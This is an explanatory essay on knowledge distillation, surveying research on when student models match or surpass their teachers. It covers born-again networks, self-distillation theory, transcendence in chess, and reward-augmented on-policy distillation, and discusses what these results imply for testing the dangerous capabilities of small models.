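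Liu and colleagues then switched to a stronger teacher trained on larger and more varied data. The student's average rose by about 4 points, even though it still had the full dataset. Distillation was therefore most useful when examples were scarce or when the teacher could provide information missing from the student's own data.

Liu and colleagues suggest that with enough data a student can acquire most of its teacher's knowledge directly. But with the first teacher, the student stopped benefiting from distillation when it was still 15 points behind the teacher. Since both models had seen the same instruction data, the gap probably came from the teacher's size and earlier training.

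Hazardous technical knowledge is likely to be scarce in a small model's training data, so a knowledgeable teacher could greatly increase what the student can do. Even a student that never matches its teacher may be much more dangerous than an undistilled model of the same size.

### A hypothesis about knowledge and reasoning

A model can't work out the year a particular museum opened by thinking harder; it must either know the fact or look it up. Li compared 30 models with and without extended thinking and found that thinking added only about 2 points on average and nothing in the hardest tier. A method of reasoning, by contrast, is compact. Once a model has learned how to test a program or check a proof, it can apply the method to many problems, and if it can tell when an attempt has failed, it can try again.

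This suggests that the teacher bound should hold best on tasks that need rare or tacit knowledge, and worst on tasks that a model can solve through search, reasoning and steps it can check. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that experts seldom write down, such as how to work out why a laboratory procedure failed. If the knowledge is so rare that the flagship also lacks it, the two models will score about equally, as they do on Li's most obscure facts.

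The o3 and o4-mini results fit the hypothesis. Although o4-mini knew far fewer facts, METR estimated that it could complete software tasks of about 75 minutes half the time, compared with 90 minutes for o3, and it even led o3 in one of three categories of hacking challenges. The GPT-5.6 family gives a more mixed picture. These scores come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of the three models:

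| Test | Sol (flagship) | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 64.6% | 63.4% | 62.7% |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 48.3% | 35% | 30.4% |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 90.4% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83% | 68.3% | 58.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzles) | 7.78% | 0.8% | 0.18% |

The first two rows match the hypothesis's prediction. Luna is within 2 points of Sol in software engineering, where a program can be run and tested, but 18 points behind in medicinal chemistry, which demands specialised knowledge. Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on the software test, so a ceiling on scores doesn't fully explain the near-tie. However, chemistry problems also require reasoning, and OpenAI reported no test of pure recall for the family.

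The last two rows count against the hypothesis. Luna trails Sol by 24.5 points on FrontierMath, whose answers are checkable. Specialised mathematical knowledge may explain part of that gap, but it can't explain the gap on ARC-AGI-3, which requires very little knowledge of the world. Sol's score there is low, but almost ten times Terra's. Liu and colleagues' results also count against the hypothesis. Their distilled student trailed its teacher by 17 points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and by only 12 on GPQA's science questions.

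Large models therefore seem to have an advantage in some kinds of reasoning as well as in knowledge. A narrower version of the hypothesis fits better, which is that small models come closest to large ones on familiar kinds of problems, where training can supply plenty of practice with checkable answers. Larger models would still do better on new kinds of problems.

Access to tools complicates the other half of the hypothesis. Luna answered 83.3% of the BrowseComp questions, which are about facts that are hard to find online. A small model with web search may recover many of the facts it can't store, so a test of unaided recall could make it look safer than it is in use. Searching helps much less with know-how that nobody has written down.

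If the hypothesis is right, dangerous-capability tests without web access should show small models trailing their flagship sibling most on questions such as why a virology experiment went wrong. Web access should help them catch up more on published facts than on tacit skills. They should come closest to the flagship, and sometimes pass it, on familiar coding and mathematics problems. The hypothesis would be wrong if small models often beat the flagship on rare knowledge without looking anything up, or fell far behind it on familiar, checkable problems at equal inference budgets.

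## How imitation alone can produce a student better than its teacher

A smaller student usually performs worse than its teacher because it has less capacity to represent what the teacher learned. A student of the same size doesn't have this limitation. In image classification, students trained only to copy a teacher of their own size often perform slightly better than the teacher.

### Born-again networks

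Furlanello and colleagues called such students born-again networks. They first trained a teacher on labelled images. Then they trained a new network of the same design, starting from new random values, to match the teacher's probabilities on the same images. This student could teach a second generation, and the second could teach a third. The images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with ten and a hundred categories respectively.

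The table gives error rates for four versions of DenseNet, a design for image classifiers. The last column covers ensembles, which average the predictions of two generations of students and so run two networks on every image.

| DenseNet version | Parameters | CIFAR-10 teacher | CIFAR-10 single student | CIFAR-100 teacher | CIFAR-100 single student | CIFAR-100 ensemble of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
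| 112-33 | 6.3 million | 3.84% | 3.61% | 18.25% | 16.95% | 15.77% |
| 90-60 | 16.1 million | 3.81% | 3.50% | 17.69% | 16.69% | 15.39% |
| 80-80 | 22.4 million | 3.48% | 3.49% | 17.16% | 16.36% | 15.46% |
| 80-120 | 50.4 million | 3.37% | 3.54% | 16.87% | 16.00% | 15.13% |

On CIFAR-100, where these students learned from the teacher's probabilities alone, each student's error rate was 0.8 to 1.3 points below its teacher's. On CIFAR-10, the two largest students did slightly worse than their teachers, as did the largest of four students with a different design, Wide-ResNet. The other five of the eight CIFAR-10 students beat their teachers.

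Chance plays a part in gains this small. Furlanello and colleagues trained another student from each DenseNet teacher, changing only the random seed, and the smallest network's error was 17.61% instead of 16.95%. Still, all eight of these CIFAR-100 students beat their teachers, so it is fairly certain that the improvement is real. Later generations did not always improve further. The best single network, a third-generation student, reached 15.5% error, compared with 17.16% for the original teacher in its line, but in another line the third generation was slightly worse than the first.

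Students that only copied their teachers did better than students that also trained on the true labels. However, the teachers had already learned to classify nearly all the training images correctly, so the students copied very few mistakes. The teachers' errors came on new images, and the students never saw those answers.

The language results depend more on the true data. Furlanello and colleagues measured perplexity on the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of English text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The smaller teacher scored 80.05 and its student 76.97, while the larger teacher scored 71.87 and its student 68.56. But the students beat their teachers only when they also learned from the actual next word. The teachers were far from perfect even on their training text, which may be why copying them was not enough.

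A few students outperform larger teachers. One student with 10.1 million parameters had an error rate of 17.3% on CIFAR-100, while its teacher had 17.69%. Cutting the student to 5.1 million parameters raised its error to 19.83%. Imitation can therefore improve accuracy by more than a modest reduction in size lowers it, at least in image classifiers.

### What the teacher's probabilities add

To see where the improvement came from, Furlanello and colleagues split the training signal into two parts. At a temperature of 1, the gradient for the student's score on option i is

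pᵢ − qᵢ

where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. Training raises the score when this number is negative and lowers it when it is positive. With a true label instead of a teacher, q is 1 for the right option and 0 for all the others.

Suppose the student gives the right option a probability of 0.6. The true label then produces a gradient of −0.4 for that option. A teacher that gives it 0.95 produces nearly the same gradient, −0.35, but a teacher that gives it only 0.7 produces −0.1. The student therefore gets a smaller gradient from images on which the teacher is less confident, much as if those images had less weight in training. The rest of the signal comes from the teacher's probabilities for the wrong options.

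Two control experiments removed some of this information. In one, students learned from the true labels, with each image weighted in proportion to the teacher's confidence in its top answer. This lowered the CIFAR-100 error by only 0.1 points on average over the four DenseNets, and only two of the four improved. In the other, students copied the teacher's probabilities after the researchers had shuffled all but the highest. The student could still learn how uncertain the teacher was, but not that a garbage truck looks more like a BMW than like a carrot. All four students beat their teachers, by 0.4 points on average, compared with 1.0 for ordinary copying. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about which wrong answers are plausible, though some of it remains when the student can learn only how uncertain the teacher is.

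### Why an imperfect copy can be better

A student that matched its teacher perfectly would make all the same mistakes. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled an image classifier into a network of the same design on CIFAR-100, adding more and more artificial images labelled by the teacher. As they added images, the student agreed with the teacher more often, and its accuracy fell back towards the teacher's. In a test with a simpler network and handwritten digits, the student came to agree with its teacher on more than 99% of test images and was no more accurate than it.

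The improvement therefore comes from the places where the student fails to copy its teacher, but why do those failures tend to favour the right answer? They don't always. When Stanton and colleagues used an ensemble of three networks as the teacher, closer copying slightly raised the student's accuracy, because the ensemble was much better than the student and departing from it did more harm than good. A small model learning from a much stronger flagship model is in a similar position.

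The best-understood explanation is regularisation, which means discouraging a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, proved for one class of models that each round of self-distillation (distillation into a copy of the same design) restricts the student to a simpler solution. The linear-regression analysis by Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, makes the mechanism easy to follow. Training with a penalty of strength λ keeps only a fraction of each pattern in the data:

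σ² / (σ² + λ)

Here σ measures how strongly the pattern shows up in the inputs. A student that learns from the teacher's predictions with the same penalty multiplies each pattern by σ²/(σ² + λ) again. If λ is 1, the teacher keeps 90% of a strong pattern with σ² = 9 and 20% of a weak one with σ² = 0.25. Its student keeps 81% and 4%, and the student's own student keeps 73% and less than 1%. No stage adds new information about the task, but the first student may lose mostly noise, because random errors in the labels distort the weak patterns most. Further generations shrink the strong patterns too, and performance eventually falls.

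This account predicts larger gains when the labels are worse. Das and Sanghavi found this in image classification, where students that copied only the teacher gained nothing when the labels were clean and steadily more as the researchers corrupted them. *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) describes the process as averaging labels over similar examples. If ten photographs of cats look alike and three are labeled "dog", averaging gives all ten a target of about 70% cat. A student that picks the most likely label then gets all ten right, including the three that were mislabeled.

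Label noise can't be the full explanation, because CIFAR's labels are mostly correct. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proposes that a student combines features as an ensemble does. A car is recognisable from its wheels, its headlights or its windows. One network may happen to learn wheels and then, instead of learning headlights, memorise the few training images in which the wheels are hidden. Another network, with different starting values, may learn headlights, so an ensemble of the two has both features. A student that learns headlights by itself also gets both, because the teacher's probabilities force it to learn wheels too.

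In their idealised setting, a single network has an error of about 0.5μ, where μ is a constant that depends on the data. A self-distilled student has an error of at most 0.26μ, and a sufficiently large ensemble at most 0.01μ. In their experiments with one network design on CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 71.7% for a single network, 73.1% after self-distillation and 76.9% for an ensemble of ten. A single network distilled from that ensemble reached 73.7%, which is 2 points above the average single network and about 3 points below the ensemble.

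Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, found that accuracy did not improve steadily with each generation, though it should if students collect features in this way. Their teachers were stronger than those in earlier studies, and their students also learned from true labels. One round raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97.15% to between 97.24% and 97.40%, depending on the weight given to the true labels. Results after the second and third rounds were mixed, and an ensemble outperformed repeated self-distillation throughout.

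Pham and colleagues suggest instead that students find flatter solutions, which tend to work better on new data. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. But their results are evidence against flatness as a full explanation. In the runs without heavy data augmentation, a training method that seeks flat solutions directly, without a teacher, reached 96.25%. The best student reached 95.84%, although its solution was flatter by the researchers' measures.

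That comparison also shows that when a student outperforms its teacher, it may mean only that the developer could have trained the teacher better. The advantage also seems to shrink with more data. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found in experiments that self-distillation helped most when training examples were scarce. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) proved for two simple kinds of model that distillation and ordinary training eventually reach the same solution, and that the teacher only helps the student get there faster. Large language models train on enormous amounts of text, so these effects are probably smaller for them than for image classifiers that train on the same 50,000 pictures many times.

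### Averaging out a teacher's errors

A student can also outperform its teacher through how it picks its answers. Suppose a question has seven possible answers, and the teacher gives the right one 40% of the time and each of the six wrong ones 10% of the time. A student that copies these probabilities and samples its answers from them is also right 40% of the time.

Lowering the temperature at which the student samples its answers makes likely answers even more likely. The student is right 73% of the time at T = 0.5 and 98% of the time at T = 0.25. If it always gives its most likely answer, it is always right, because the teacher's errors were scattered over six options while its correct answers all fell on one.

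Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved a general version in *Transcendence* (2024) and tested it on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the players' ratings or the rules. They then measured each model's strength in 300 games against a chess engine.

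At a temperature close to zero, a model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 played at around 1500, as did a model trained on games by players rated up to 1300. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 higher than an opponent should score more than 90% of the available points, so the first model was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. Most of the benefit of the lower temperature came from a few positions, where the model avoided blunders that individual players make. Averaged over all positions, the lower temperature raised the expected chance of winning by only 2 percentage points per move, but these gains add up over a game.

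The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those players' moves were less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random slips. But the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 isn't just random slips, because the stronger player knows things that averaging over weaker players would not reveal.

Averaging can also make a student worse, because it removes a teacher's errors only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a teacher answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a student that always gives the teacher's most common answer will always get that question wrong.

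### Getting the same gain from the teacher

In the example with seven answers, a tester can get the same improvement from the teacher by majority vote. If the tester asks the question five times and takes the most common answer, breaking ties at random, the result is right about 60% of the time. With 25 independent attempts it is right more than 90% of the time, and with 100, more than 99.9%. If the teacher is a language model giving one-word answers, the tester can instead lower the temperature, which takes no extra compute.

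The student therefore doesn't exceed the teacher bound, because the teacher's best score on this question is 100%, not 40%. It appears to exceed the bound only when the tester elicits the student's abilities fully and the teacher's badly. Chess players differ from AI teachers because nobody can make a person retry the same move a hundred times without remembering the earlier attempts.

With longer answers, choosing the most likely word at every step doesn't always lead to the most common final answer, so a tester may need to sample many answers from the teacher and take a vote. A student that had learned to give the teacher's majority answer straight away would then beat the teacher when each model had one attempt, but only match it when each had a hundred. Its advantage would be needing fewer attempts to reach the same answer.

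Developers can build this kind of sharpening into a model. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a way to train a language model towards its own output probabilities, adjusted to make likely answers likelier. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well when it was its own teacher as when its teacher had 7 billion parameters. With itself as teacher, it scored 5.6 points higher on the GSM8K word problems and 1.6 points higher on a harder set, though both differences could be chance.

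A similar saving is possible for diffusion models, which produce text or images by refining a whole block over many steps. *Beyond Single Tokens* (Hoogeboom, Ruhe et al., 2026) distilled such models into students that needed fewer steps and produced samples as good as their teachers' or better. The teachers treat the tokens within each step as independent, so errors build up, whereas the students learn to coordinate the tokens. The result concerns sample quality and is not evidence that the students acquired new skills.

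### Combining several teachers

Voting can't recover the gain as easily when a student learns from several teachers with different knowledge. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied this with a world of fictional people and places, so that a language model could not have learned any of the facts in advance. Simulated experts, each with partial knowledge of this world, wrote short paragraphs about it, and the model was trained on their text.

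In the first experiment, every expert got only 20% of the facts right, but their errors were independent. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. In the second experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, concentrated in a few areas, and wrote more often about those areas. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy. It was better overall than any of its teachers, but on each question at least one of them could have given the right answer.

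The third experiment tested whether the model could combine facts from different experts. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, while neither could say where the company's founder was born. The model never saw the combined fact. It answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing based on which names appear most often. Rephrasing the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%.

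Imitation comes closest to producing a new capability when a student learns from several specialists, which matters for developers who merge specialist models this way. A virology specialist and a programming specialist might each score below a threshold that requires both skills. Their student could score higher than either, and a developer who had tested the teachers only separately would not have expected it. Testing the two specialists working together would be a fairer comparison. When there is only one teacher, it already has all the component skills that the student learns from it.

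Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of skills. The student in the third experiment combined facts that its teachers had written down, and it answered questions in a format it had practised.

### Weaker teachers in pretraining

Most of the experiments so far involve image classifiers, chess or invented facts. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, studied distillation during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. They trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens. Each taught a student with 1.7 billion parameters, which trained on 50 billion tokens using a mixture of the true next token and the teacher's probabilities. For each teacher, they tried several mixtures and reported the best.

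One teacher, with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training, was smaller than its student and trained on less data. It still improved the student's results on 15 benchmarks by an average of 1.3% compared with the same student trained without a teacher, or about half a percentage point on a baseline average of 40.1%. But it made the student slightly worse at predicting text, and the two weakest teachers made the student worse on every measure.

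The weak teacher averaged only 37.8%, so the student would have beaten it by training on the text alone. Lu and Liu show that an inferior teacher can still add something useful. With weak teachers, the best mixture usually put about 80% of the weight on the true text, so the students were not learning by imitation alone. Training only on the teacher's probabilities was generally worse than training on a mixture.

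The setup closest to born-again networks used a teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student. The teacher averaged 39.9%, and its student improved by 1.5%, to roughly 40.7%. Most of the larger gains came from stronger teachers, and those students scored below their teachers. The teacher with 8 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, averaged 46.6%, while its student averaged only about 41%. That teacher also improved its student less than a version with a tenth of the training did, which fits the capacity gap.

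Furlanello and colleagues found that a weak teacher can hold back a strong student. On CIFAR-100, a DenseNet that learned from a very small Wide-ResNet had an error rate of 24.9%, compared with its teacher's 30.1%. The same DenseNet had an error rate of only 17.7% when trained on labels. A student can therefore beat its teacher and still fall well short of its own potential.

### What carries over to dangerous capabilities

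These results refute the teacher bound as a general law, since nothing about imitation prevents a student from doing better than its teacher. But they are only weak evidence that a small commercial model will exceed a flagship. Most born-again students were as large as their teachers, while a small model usually starts behind by much more than the one point or so that self-distillation tends to add. In the earlier hypothetical, the flagship was two points below the cybersecurity threshold. A one-point gain would not have crossed it, and any developer that close should worry about measurement error anyway.

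Fewer errors could matter more in long tasks. If an attack has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the attack 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A student that learned to avoid its teacher's occasional slips could therefore seem to have gained a new ability, much as the chess model gained hundreds of rating points from small improvements per move. But an attacker with access to the teacher could get much of the same reliability by retrying steps, voting among answers and checking results. If the teacher seemed safe only because testers gave it one attempt, the student's success shows that the test underestimated the teacher.

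The imitation argument is weakest for skills that the teacher never shows. Zhang and colleagues write that their results give no evidence that a model can produce solutions human experts couldn't devise. If a teacher almost never finds a working exploit, a vote over its answers won't select one. Teachers can pass on more than their answers reveal. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise a digit it had never seen, but its teacher could already recognise that digit. If a small model can do something its teacher can't, even when the teacher has many attempts and good tools, it most likely learned the skill from another source, such as different training data or rewards for solving problems.

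## How rewards and extra training data carry a student past its teacher

In plain distillation, a student that copies its teacher exactly does best on the training objective. Once the student also learns from something the teacher did not supply, such as a program that checks answers, new data or a second teacher, the objective no longer limits the student to the teacher's level. The student may still fall short because it is small or because the extra signal is weak.

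A reward for correct answers shows this most clearly. Reinforcement learning on a language model usually maximises

E over y ~ p of [ r(y) ] − β · KL(p ‖ q)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, p is the student's probabilities, and q is those of a reference model that the student should stay close to. The constant β sets the penalty for moving away. If the reference model is the teacher, the best possible student has

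p(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the student's target odds of being right are the teacher's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5, a teacher that is right 40% of the time gives the student a target of 83%. The target is higher than the teacher's accuracy on every question the teacher sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, though a small student may not reach it. If the teacher never gives the right answer, the target is zero too.

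New data helps only if it contains something the teacher's signal lacks. When Liu and colleagues combined distillation with ordinary training on a dataset's own answers, the results did not change significantly, probably because the teacher had already learned from the same dataset. Specialist teachers have more to add. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), which studied models that work with images, merged several specialists into one student and then distilled from them. The student scored 48.4 on a visual reasoning test called TreeBench, beating its main teacher, the specialist in that domain (44.2), but not its best teacher, a specialist from another domain (48.6).

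### Distilling first and rewarding afterwards

The simplest way to add a reward is to train the student further after distillation, without its teacher. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the student's score on HMMT, a mathematics competition, from 31.7% to 46.4%, above the teacher's 41.7%. On most other tests, the student narrowed the gap but still scored below the teacher. It scored 67.4% to the teacher's 70.0% on the 2025 AIME, another mathematics competition, and 61.1% to 65.9% on the coding test LiveCodeBench.

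*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. After reinforcement learning on code, a student with 14 billion parameters scored 78.0% and 74.8% on two editions of LiveCodeBench. The teacher, which had 48 times as many parameters, scored 74.8% and 73.3%. Because the teacher-student pair is documented, this is direct evidence that a student trained with distillation and then rewards can outscore a much larger teacher on a coding benchmark.

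### Combining a checker's marks with the teacher's scores

Developers can also use both signals at once. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes two Chinese models, MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4, that learned from specialist teachers through on-policy distillation. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers, and MiMo's training could mix their scores with rewards for correct outcomes. A typical round of such training has four steps:

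1. The student writes several answers to the same question, say eight.
2. A program marks each answer 1 or 0, by comparing it with the known solution or running code against tests. Training uses the distance of each mark from the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.6 and each wrong one about −0.5.
3. The teacher scores each token of each answer. The score is log q − log p, as in plain on-policy distillation.
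4. The update adds the two signals, giving each token a total of (log q − log p) + α · A. Here A is the answer's result from step 2, and α sets how much it counts.

Suppose α = 1 and the answer is right. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gave it 0.2, the total is −0.4 + 1.6 = +1.2, so training reinforces a token that the teacher's score alone would have discouraged. If the student gave a token 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.02, the total is −3.0 + 1.6 = −1.4, and training still suppresses it. When all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, A is zero and only the teacher's scores remain. The reward therefore matters most on questions that the student gets right only some of the time.

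*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) gives this formula for a later model, MiMo-V2.5, and says the reward keeps the student from being limited by any single teacher. The objective allows that, but simply adding the two signals may achieve little. In *Dr. OPD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an equal mix with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, both from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The teacher averaged 34.1% on five mathematics benchmarks. Plain distillation raised the student's average from 22.6% to 25.3%, and adding the reward raised it only to 25.6%.

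Their own method, Dr. OPD, uses the reward to decide how closely the student should follow the teacher at each token. It estimates whether moving towards the teacher there would make the student's answers more likely to be right. The estimate, c, is positive if following the teacher helps and negative if it hurts. The teacher's score for that token then gets the weight

w = 1 + 0.4 · c / σ, kept between 0.001 and 3

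where σ is the typical size of c for that question. A token with an estimate of typical size gets a weight of 1.4 if the teacher's advice helps and 0.6 if it hurts.

With this method the student averaged 35.0%, just above its teacher. It led on three of the five benchmarks, including the 2025 AIME, where it scored 23.5% to the teacher's 16.9%. It still trailed in coding, averaging 48.4% to the teacher's 52.7%. A student that started from a version without instruction training reached only 18.6% in mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute its small gain partly to its low starting accuracy, which meant it produced few correct answers that could be rewarded.

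Wang and colleagues also proved that only a perfect copy of the teacher minimises the objective, whatever positive weights the method uses. The reward therefore affects which of the teacher's habits the student picks up first. Training stopped after only 50 steps, long before the student could become a copy, and by then it had learned mostly the habits that helped. Dr. OPD is closer to the imperfect copying of born-again networks than to ordinary reinforcement learning, except that a reward influences how the student differs from its teacher.

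The lead of 0.9 points is fragile. Of the five weighting strengths that Wang and colleagues tried, only 0.4 took the student past its teacher, and the next best gave 33.1%. They also checked the student on the test sets every ten steps and reported its best result, which probably overstates its performance slightly. More importantly, the teacher was far from its own limit, since another copy of the same 4-billion-parameter model scored 55.2% on these benchmarks after reinforcement learning. The student beat the teacher's existing score, but a tester who trained the teacher to elicit its capabilities would have scored it about 20 points higher.

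### Going further in the direction of improvement

A student can also benefit from rewards that only its teacher received. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, compare the teacher with a reference model, ideally the same model before reinforcement learning. The difference between the two shows what the rewards changed. Their method, ExOPD, trains the student to make the same change and then go further. Its target is

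log p(y) = log q(y) + (λ − 1) · [ log q(y) − log ref(y) ] + constant

where ref is the reference model's probabilities and the constant makes the student's probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 1 this is plain distillation. Values between 0 and 1 aim for a student between the reference model and the teacher, and values above 1 aim beyond the teacher.

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the teacher's chance of a right answer from 20% to 40%. At λ = 1.25, the student's target is 46%. The method amplifies the teacher's change whether or not it was an improvement, so if training had lowered the teacher's chance from 50% to 40%, the target would be 38%. Yang and colleagues found that λ = 1.25 worked well and that 1.5 could make training unstable, because the student began to favor tokens with extreme differences between teacher and reference.

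In the first experiments, the student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the teachers were copies of the same model trained further with reinforcement learning in mathematics or coding. The mathematics teacher averaged 46.0% on four sets of competition problems, while the student averaged 46.5% after plain distillation and 48.0% after ExOPD. In coding, the teacher scored 61.2%, and the student scored 60.8% after plain distillation and 62.1% after ExOPD. A single student that learned from both teachers also beat each teacher in that teacher's domain.

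Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought the mathematics teacher to only 46.9%, so stopping the teacher's training early does not fully explain the student's lead. However, ExOPD did not carry the student past a teacher that was much more capable. When the teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 59.7%, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 45.3% with ExOPD and 42.6% with plain distillation.

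Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, instead use the student's own history to set the direction of improvement. They first measured where a student and its teacher disagree, and found that the average disagreement was 3.5 times as large on style tokens, such as formatting and stock phrases, as on mathematical tokens. Much of plain distillation therefore trains the student to imitate the teacher's style.

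Fang and colleagues' method compares the current student with its own pretrained version, from before it learned to follow instructions and reason at length. The comparison shows which tokens later training made more or less likely. The method strengthens these changes only where the teacher would move the token's probability in the same direction. It uses no reward for correct answers. When they removed the requirement that the teacher agree, the student's answers shrank to about six tokens and it scored zero on every test.

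A student with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.11% on six mathematics benchmarks, while its teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaged 73.82%. Plain distillation reached 65.74%. The student beat the teacher on four benchmarks and trailed on two. Fang and colleagues evaluated the final version of each student rather than the best one. The result is more convincing than Dr. OPD's narrow win, but whether the student is smaller than its teacher depends on whether one counts all of the teacher's 30 billion parameters or only the roughly 3 billion it uses for each token.

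### What counts as a smaller model

The teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The 8-billion-parameter student is dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token. The student is therefore less than a third of its teacher's total size but uses more than twice as many parameters per token.

| Student (dense) | Teacher | Teacher's active parameters | Student's mathematics score | Teacher's score |
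|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (Fang and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 76.1% | 73.8% |
| 4 billion (Fang and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 70.6% | 73.8% |
| 1.7 billion (Fang and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 53.1% | 73.8% |
| 4 billion (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 45.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.7 billion (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 35.0% | 34.1% |

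The three groups used different benchmarks and settings, so scores can be compared only within a row, except that the first three rows can also be compared with each other. Those three rows suggest that active parameters matter a lot in mathematics. The student with the most active parameters passed the teacher, the next came within about 3 points, and the only one with fewer than the teacher trailed it by about 21. But in Li's tests of factual recall, total parameters predicted scores better, so the 8-billion-parameter student could outperform its teacher at competition mathematics and still recall far fewer facts about virology.

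In *A Stronger Teacher Within*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) kept a model's total parameters fixed and changed only how many were active. Qwen3-30B-A3B normally uses 8 of its 128 experts per layer for each token. They made a copy that used all 128, which at first performed worse because the experts had not been trained to work together. They repaired the copy by distilling from the original model, then improved it with reinforcement learning. Finally, they used the expanded copy to teach the original, which still used 8 experts. They did the same with three other models.

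The table compares each expanded teacher with two versions of its student, one from plain on-policy distillation and one from ExOPD.

| Model | Mathematics: teacher | Plain student | ExOPD student | Coding: teacher | Plain student | ExOPD student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 17.3% | 16.1% | 17.7% | 20.9% | 20.6% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.3% | 34.5% | 36.2% | 34.4% | 34.3% | 35.8% |
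| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.2% | 56.7% | 59.3% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.7% | 57.5% | 59.8% | 69.5% | 68.6% | 69.1% |

The students trained with plain distillation never beat their teachers and tied them once. The ExOPD students led in seven of the eight comparisons, once by only 0.1 points. Both methods used the same teachers and the same starting points for the students, so the extrapolation accounts for the difference. A developer who makes a cheaper version of a flagship model by activating fewer experts can't assume that version is weaker.

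### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A student that beats its teacher after training with rewards may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only have become more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

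pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model might solve each of two test problems 2% of the time, giving it an average pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of over 99%. If reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@256 falls to 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised the success rate for a single attempt at the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the rate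 of solving them at least once in 256 attempts.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain much of this. The original model solved 25 very hard GSM8K problems, and Yue and colleagues found at least one attempt with valid reasoning for 24 of them. A program is also very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

By contrast, distillation from DeepSeek-R1 let a 7-billion-parameter student solve more problems than it could before, however many attempts it was given, so the teacher had passed on abilities that the student had lacked or almost never shown. If Yue and colleagues are right, a student that goes through distillation and then reinforcement learning could beat its teacher on the first attempt but solve fewer problems when both get hundreds of attempts. The student-teacher comparisons above don't settle this, because they measured average accuracy per attempt.

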